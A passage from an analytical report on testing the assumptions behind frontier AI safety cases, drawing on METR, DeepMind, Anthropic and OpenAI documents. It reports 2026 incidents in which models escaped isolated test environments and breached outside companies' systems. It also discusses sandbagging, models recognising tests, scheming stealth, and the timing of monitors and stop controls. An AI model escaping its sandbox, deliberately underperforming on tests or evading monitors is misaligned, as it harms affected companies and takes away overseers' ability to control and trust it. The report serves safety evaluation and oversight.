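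METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion depends on those scores and that trend, so a reviewer of a safety case built on this evaluation should examine them.

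METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests in a November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the open-ended tasks, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The longer tasks should make high readings more reliable, but the open-ended ones show that the earlier suite left out work that a computer can't check, which no change of curve could have revealed.

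### Narrow questions or direct judgement?

SaferAI's researchers posted online about their method of multiplying separate estimates. A critic replied that they would get better estimates by describing the AI model to experts and asking them directly for the total damage.

The critic mainly objected that attackers and defenders respond to profit and loss. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more people will attempt it. If companies lose a lot of money, they will spend more on defence, and attackers will run out of easy targets. Defenders can use AI to find their own weaknesses, and governments may intervene if losses become severe. A model that multiplies fixed quantities leaves out all of these responses, whereas an expert who estimates total damage can account for them.

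The simplified example shows how much these responses could matter. In each row, the assistant is available with its safeguards, and expected damage without it is still 100 units a year.

| Response to the assistant | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.4% | 40 |
| Attackers double their attempts | 20 | 1.4% | 180 |
| Defenders halve the chance of success | 10 | 0.7% | −30 |
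| Both | 20 | 0.7% | 40 |

Holding both sides fixed could make the estimate far too low or too high. It could also give the right answer by accident, as in the last row, and an analyst who saw only the total would not know that the attackers had changed their behaviour.

SaferAI's researchers had said that experts find it easier to agree on narrow questions. The critic's second argument was that if experts agree on every input and still disagree about the total, they must disagree with the equation that connects the two. Using only the inputs would then replace the experts' doubts with the organisers' choice of model, and the narrow range of results would hide how uncertain the experts were.

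SaferAI's researchers replied that experts in their workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about. They cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question into parts gave better estimates than asking for the total, but conceded that those findings might not apply to cyber risk. Experts who are asked for the total still have to model attackers and defenders in their heads, where nobody can inspect the reasoning, and two experts may give different totals because they imagined different attacks. With narrow questions, the experts are at least all estimating the same thing. Their answers also show where the risk comes from, which a developer needs to know when choosing a safeguard.

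They accepted that the biggest drawback of their models was probably that they were static, and they didn't know whether the benefit of asking easier questions remains once the answers are multiplied together. The critic wanted experts to explain their reasoning and welcomed better data on narrow questions, as long as the data informed a judgement about the total instead of determining it. The two sides still disagree about whether the equation or an expert's judgement should determine the final estimate.

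A forecasting contest could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign comparable experts to groups and give every group the same information. One group would forecast a quantity that somebody will later publish, such as next year's ransomware losses. Another would answer narrow questions, and the researchers would multiply the answers to estimate the same quantity. A third group could answer the narrow questions and then adjust the product, which is closer to what the critic recommends. The researchers would score the estimates across many types of attack and several years, using a rule that penalises both inaccuracy and false precision.

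The contest would have to include years in which attackers or defenders changed their behaviour, since a static model could do well when little changes. It could not test estimates of uplift directly, because nobody can observe the same year without AI. It would also provide little evidence about disasters too rare to occur during the contest.

Without waiting for the result, a developer can ask each expert one extra question about the total and compare the answer with the total that the equation produces from that expert's inputs. Suppose an expert accepts every default in the simplified example but puts the added risk at 200 units instead of 40. Either the expert has made a mistake or the equation omits something the expert considers important, and a short conversation should reveal which.

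### Rival models, averages and bounds

Comparing rival models, as nuclear analysts do, is the most direct way to check a model whose structure is in doubt. The comparison is more convincing if the analyst chooses the alternatives before seeing their results and includes one that a critic would have proposed. Agreement between the models is evidence only about the assumptions on which they differ. Because METR's 11 curves all assumed a link between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is, comparing them could not test that link.

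Sometimes the analyst can connect two rival models with a new parameter. In the simplified example, the analyst could assume that a 1% rise in the chance of success raises the number of attempts by e%. With e = 0, the number of attempts does not change and the added risk is the original 40 units. With e = 1, attempts rise from 10 to 14 and the added risk is 96 units, just inside the limit. The analyst can then look for evidence that e is below its break-even value of about 1.06.

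A parameter of this kind can dominate a forecast. In a January list of the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) described a parameter in the AI Futures timelines model that controls how far growth in horizons outpaces a steady exponential. Changing it moves the predicted arrival of an AI system that automates coding between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value.

Model averaging combines rivals instead of choosing between them. The analyst gives each model a weight that reflects how credible it is, with the weights adding up to one, and calculates

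average risk = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

Suppose the original model gives an expected harm of 40 units, and a model in which attackers double their attempts gives 180. With weights of 70% and 30%, the average is 82 units, which meets a limit of 100. The average exceeds that limit once the second model's weight rises above about 43%. If the criterion instead requires 95% confidence that the risk is below 100 units, the case fails once that weight exceeds 5%, which readers couldn't tell from the average alone.

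The weights are hard to justify. With enough data, the analyst can base them on how well each model predicts held-out results. METR's comparison suggests that this may achieve little, since several curves predicted about equally well on the available tasks but gave different horizons for the strongest model. Without data, the analyst has to base the weights on expert judgement. In both cases, a model that nobody thought of has a weight of zero.

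Bounding avoids assigning weights to different model structures by using the worst one that anyone can defend. If a safety case still passes with every cheating attempt counted as a success, nobody has to settle the scoring rule. If two safeguards might share a weakness, the analyst can give credit only for the stronger one. But a bound may be too wide to be useful, as the figure of over 270 hours was for GPT-5.6 Sol.

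If a risk model omits a pathway, analysts need to estimate a bound on that pathway's risk separately and add it to the total. Under the NRC's guidance, a plant operator can do this for accidents that its risk model leaves out. If the operator cannot show that the missing accidents are unimportant to the decision, it can extend the risk model or restrict what it asks permission to do. An AI developer could similarly restrict an AI model to vetted users until the developer has studied how the public might misuse it.

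### Listing the assumptions

Someone has to notice a structural assumption before anyone can test it. The NRC has nuclear analysts list the sources of model uncertainty and the assumptions they made in response. An assumption is key if a reasonable alternative could change the decision, so whether it is key depends on the decision being made.

The list of six assumptions behind Clymer and colleagues' misuse model is a good start, but it doesn't include an alternative to each assumption or show whether the verdict would still hold under that alternative. For the assumption that the number of attempts is fixed, the entry for the simplified example could read: "The assistant may attract attackers. The case fails if the assistant raises the number of attempts by more than 43%."

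METR's evaluations have moved towards stating such claims openly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to METR's questionnaire about key claims from an earlier pilot. In September, METR (2026) organised its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 around two questions: whether the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. The second question covers acceleration that a test of the new model alone would miss.

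A list contains only what its authors thought of, and they may share blind spots. A reviewer from another field can help, as when the modeller from health economics noticed that time was missing. It can also help to ask reviewers to assume that the system has caused serious harm and to explain how.

### Comparison with outside data

Records from actual use can reveal an error that everyone involved has overlooked. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict forecasts based on benchmark time horizons. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 13% in March. That is lower than the benchmark would suggest, since a model with a horizon of 11.3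 hours, METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, should succeed on more than half of tasks that length.

The comparison does not show that METR measured its tasks wrongly, because the two kinds of work differ. OpenAI's researchers work on projects with a history and unclear goals, while METR's tasks are self-contained and have definite answers. METR has itself warned that horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. The discrepancy is mildly reassuring for an inability argument about automating research, since the benchmark appears to overstate what models can do in a real laboratory. It is less reassuring for one about cyber attacks, some of which resemble METR's tasks in having a clear goal and an obvious sign of success.

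Data on harm are scarcer, and a lack of incidents can be hard to interpret. In the simplified example, the original model predicts 0.14 successful attacks a year with the assistant, and the model in which attackers double their attempts predicts 0.28. Three years without a successful attack would be only about 1.5 times as likely under the first model as under the second, which is almost no evidence for the first over the second.

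Counting attempts would distinguish the models much faster. If attempts are independent and average 10 a year under one model and 20 under the other, a year with 18 recorded attempts is about 12 times as likely under the second model. A developer would get this count from its misuse logs and reports from other companies, without waiting for a disaster. But the logs would have to capture most attempts, and a developer is most likely to miss the attackers who evade its safeguards.

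## What published safety cases and recent incidents show

Outsiders can look for untested defaults only in documents that developers release. Google DeepMind has published a safety case, Anthropic has published risk reports that serve a similar purpose, and OpenAI has published guidelines for safety cases in training. In 2026, breaches at two of these companies contradicted the assumption in much AI testing that a model under evaluation cannot reach real systems outside the test.

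### Google DeepMind's inability case

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. It claimed that a misaligned model inside the company would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness to cause such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. Its evidence for the second claim was the model's results on proxy tasks, which stand in for situations that a developer can't safely create.

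*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* praises DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests. It also identifies several defaults that DeepMind did not define or defend. The table's right-hand column gives one way each default could weaken the verdict.

| Default | What the reviewers found | How it could weaken the verdict |
|---|---|---|
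| The harm in question is "severe" | No threshold for deaths or losses | A lower threshold brings in more ways to cause harm |
| Severe harm requires top human-level stealth | Large accidents have happened without any stealth | A less stealthy model could be dangerous |
| Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans | An analogy with employees, without case studies or data | A model's speed and volume of work could overwhelm human reviewers |
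| Use is limited to "internal deployment" | This could mean Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | Wider use gives the model access to more important systems |
| The tested model matches the one in use | No statement of whether the case covers tools, memory and scaffolding | Extra tools could supply an ability that the tests did not find |

Google DeepMind listed some doubts about its own safety case but still expected it to hold in the near future. According to the reviewers, the company neither quantified those doubts nor explained why they were acceptable, so readers can't tell how much a default assumption could change before the conclusion did. The reviewers had no access to any unpublished hazard analysis, so the company may have tested other values.

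### How the reviewers worked

Six people spent about one day a week for three months on the review. Each read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts before discussing it with the others, to avoid groupthink. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out four ways the model could cause harm, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case is inadequate. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's incentive to find it safe.

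The review is based mainly on public documents. Google DeepMind clarified what its top-level claim meant before the project began and was able to comment on a draft near the end. The review's main text does not report any comments from the company.

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one or had written it as research. Many of the gaps would matter less in a research paper. The reviewers attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to Google DeepMind in particular.

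Because the company had not defined severe harm, they also had to choose their own default, which they set at losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They then looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused that much harm without exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 an error in new code caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million.

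Only the CrowdStrike failure meets the reviewers' threshold for losses. Elsewhere, Google DeepMind has described severe harm as significant harm to humanity, and by that standard, perhaps neither incident counts. Both incidents show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls if it goes through a privileged route. But they were accidents, so they don't show that someone could do the same damage deliberately without being caught first. The useful break-even value would be the least stealth with which a model could cause severe harm. If that value is much lower than the stealth of the most skilled humans, showing that Gemini falls short of them is not enough.

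### What the proxy tasks supported

The reviewers weighed the test results using the idea of a likelihood ratio, but expressed it in words, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They considered numbers too subjective, partly because the tests overlapped. They examined whether the tasks represented the ability in question, whether the model reliably did badly on them, and whether a poor score would indicate poor performance in real use.

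For stealth, they found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. For situational awareness, they likewise found moderate support for a claim about the tested behaviours and weak support for a claim about deployment. The safety case depends on the deployment claims. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise a useful discipline but got little direct use from its output.

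In an invented example, a reader who starts at 50% confidence would reach 91% after moderate evidence of 10 to 1, but only 67% after weak evidence of 2 to 1. The argument needs only one of the two inabilities, so 67% confidence in each would give 89% confidence that at least one holds, if the doubts are independent. But the reviewers point out that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests. If sandbagging were the only reason to doubt either result, both would be right or both would be wrong, and the figure would stay at 67%.

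*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI let some employees use a model it had trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use. This is a clear case of passing test results that did not carry over to real use, though it doesn't show that Google DeepMind's tests would miss the same failures.

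Customers who want to build on a developer's safety case have the further problem that their oversight and tools will differ from the developer's. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. It concludes that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the AI component, but that frontier developers do not currently supply such cases.

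### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic gives its outside reviewers more access. It published a pilot report on its summer 2025 models as practice for obligations it might later adopt, along with an internal review and one by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic considered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible". Anthropic extended this judgement to future models within a stated scope. This relies on a default assumption about progress, that a new model within the scope will not differ in any way that matters.

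METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts but still had to accept many of Anthropic's claims in good faith. Its reviewers warned that their methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

METR again received an unredacted version of the later sabotage report, on Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judges that Anthropic generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February version and the revised 3 March version, with an appendix on how the two reviews differ. Readers of the revised report need the earlier review to see which weaknesses METR had found before the revision.

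METR had more substantial objections to another Anthropic document, the February 2026 risk report. According to METR (2026), Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research and development was very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR questions the report's use of survey answers, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated responses to similar surveys. METR also objects that the argument misses the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

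These objections identify two defaults, treating the survey as reliable and treating full automation as the danger point. They don't establish whether Anthropic tried alternatives to either. The choice of danger point matters because partial automation could also speed up research substantially. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and the other 20% takes as long as before, a project takes 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10 = 28% of the original time. Research would then go about 3.6 times as fast, but a test for full automation would still find people indispensable.

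Later evidence supports METR's concern but doesn't overturn Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.6. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Development had therefore sped up while automation was still incomplete. McCandlish added that it was hard to say how much of the acceleration came from AI.

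A correct verdict can also become outdated. When METR published its reviews of the February report in May, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the report nor the reviews applied to it.

McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's November analysis harder for others to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate. As a partial solution, Google DeepMind's reviewers suggest that developers disclose that the confidential evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. A developer could go further by publishing the break-even value for a confidential input and letting the reviewer confirm whether the actual value is above or below it.

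### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI developers will find it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

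The document gives guidance for future safety cases and doesn't argue that any particular model is safe, so a sensitivity analysis has no conclusion to test. But it requires developers to choose several defaults. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds for stopping training. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. Several senior managers should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run.

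The choice of threshold for test recognition could change a safety case's conclusion. Suppose a developer stops training if a model recognises more than 10% of its tests, and monitors find signs of recognition in 8% of transcripts. The model passes, but if it mentions its suspicion only half the time, the true rate is 16% and it should have failed. A safety case would need to justify the 10% threshold and provide evidence about how much recognition the monitors miss.

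The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Because the July breach began in a cybersecurity evaluation, a developer should also say whether its training safety case covers evaluations. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but was unsure they would be enough. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was describing safety cases as a process the company had already introduced.

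OpenAI has since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity and very different abilities. Moving the threshold would not correct this, because perplexity would still not measure the difference.

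### Isolated test environments

Developers test dangerous abilities in environments that are supposed to be cut off from real systems. The 2026 incidents showed that this assumption could fail at more than one company.

In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped testing and breached three companies, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations, so the models could reach organisations outside the exercise. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that the evaluations dated back to April. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes a critic's account of a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

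Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that OpenAI research models with reduced safeguards bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of both the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says the breach did not affect customer data or the operation of its products.

OpenAI had also assumed that internal deployments and frontier training runs were its highest-risk work. In August it wrote that it had focused its monitoring on them, but the breach came from an evaluation.

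OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and suspended research work in which models could run code or use tools to reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI let the work resume case by case, with stronger isolation and continuous security testing. The company also extended monitoring to all evaluations and reinforcement learning that gave tools to its more capable models. It is unclear how much these changes reflect lessons from the breach. OpenAI also had evidence that its next model, Astra, might be far more dangerous in cyber attacks, and it told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic likewise says that its later six-week delay in starting to train new models was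 unrelated to any security incident, so the delay can't count as a correction to its test environments.

Isolation failed again on 20 September, despite the August improvements. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration flaw, and that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI now says it should not rely on isolation alone, and combines it with other layers of protection.

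One of those layers is a control that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of a command, but the time before the command matters far more. Under the targets OpenAI set in August, monitors had up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after a concern surfaced, and staff had another 30 minutes to decide whether it was a false alarm. If those targets still apply, halving the stopping time would save about 17 seconds, compared with 15 minutes from halving the decision time.

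### What varying the assumption would have revealed

The expected number of breaches in a set of tests can be written as

breaches = number of runs × chance that a model tries to reach outside × chance that isolation fails

The table uses invented values for 1,000 runs.

| Chance that isolation fails | Breaches if 2% of runs involve an attempt | Breaches if 4% involve an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
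| 1% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 1 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 8 |

If the chance of failure is set at zero, doubling the number of attempts doesn't change the result. An analyst who varied only the model's behaviour would therefore conclude that the behaviour didn't matter.

The formula also helps with the dispute over Anthropic's letter. A breach requires both an attempt and a failure of isolation, so finding a misconfiguration doesn't explain why the model acted as it did. If testers had told the model to attack whatever it could reach, attempts would be expected, and preventing a breach would depend entirely on isolation. If the model had reason to think the targets were real and continued anyway, its behaviour would need a separate explanation.

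Runs that share an environment also fail together. In the table's third row, 20 of the 1,000 runs involve an attempt, and on average one attempt succeeds. If all the runs share one environment, which has a 5% chance of being open, the average is still one breach, but the likely outcomes are no breaches or 20.

Perfect isolation is an idealisation, and Barrett and colleagues recommend that safety case authors identify their idealisations and show that each is true enough for the decision. It is unclear whether anyone had published an analysis that varied the isolation assumption before these breaches. OpenAI decided to stop relying on sandboxing alone, but that doesn't show what it had tested earlier. Ozer and colleagues' containment model varies the strength of the controls around an agent, but they built it in response to the July intrusion.

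### Why the incidents do not give a failure rate

A single breach shows that the default assumption of perfect isolation was wrong for that environment. If the developer can produce no test or argument that supported the assumption, the breach can also show that the developer had not defended it. The September failure also shows that a repaired environment needs new evidence.

The incidents are very weak evidence of how often isolation fails. Suppose three test environments are known to have failed. If developers had used 300 comparable environments, the failure rate would be 1%, and if they had used 30,000, it would be 0.01%. If developers noticed and disclosed only one failure in ten, those rates would rise to 10% and 0.1%. The plausible rates therefore range from 0.01% to 10%, a factor of 1,000, and nobody outside the companies knows the numbers needed to narrow that range.

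Disclosed incidents are also unlikely to be a random sample of all incidents. A breach that damages another company is harder to keep quiet than one that a developer discovers and closes internally. A company that investigates thoroughly and reports what it finds may appear less safe than one that does neither. The number of known incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would therefore be a poor way to compare their isolation.

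OpenAI's testing could supply better data. The company continuously has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break out of their environments. If it published the number of attempts and escapes, along with the models and environments involved, outsiders could calculate an escape rate for those tests. To apply that rate to real training runs, they would also need evidence that the models were trying as hard as they could and that the next model would not be much better at escaping.
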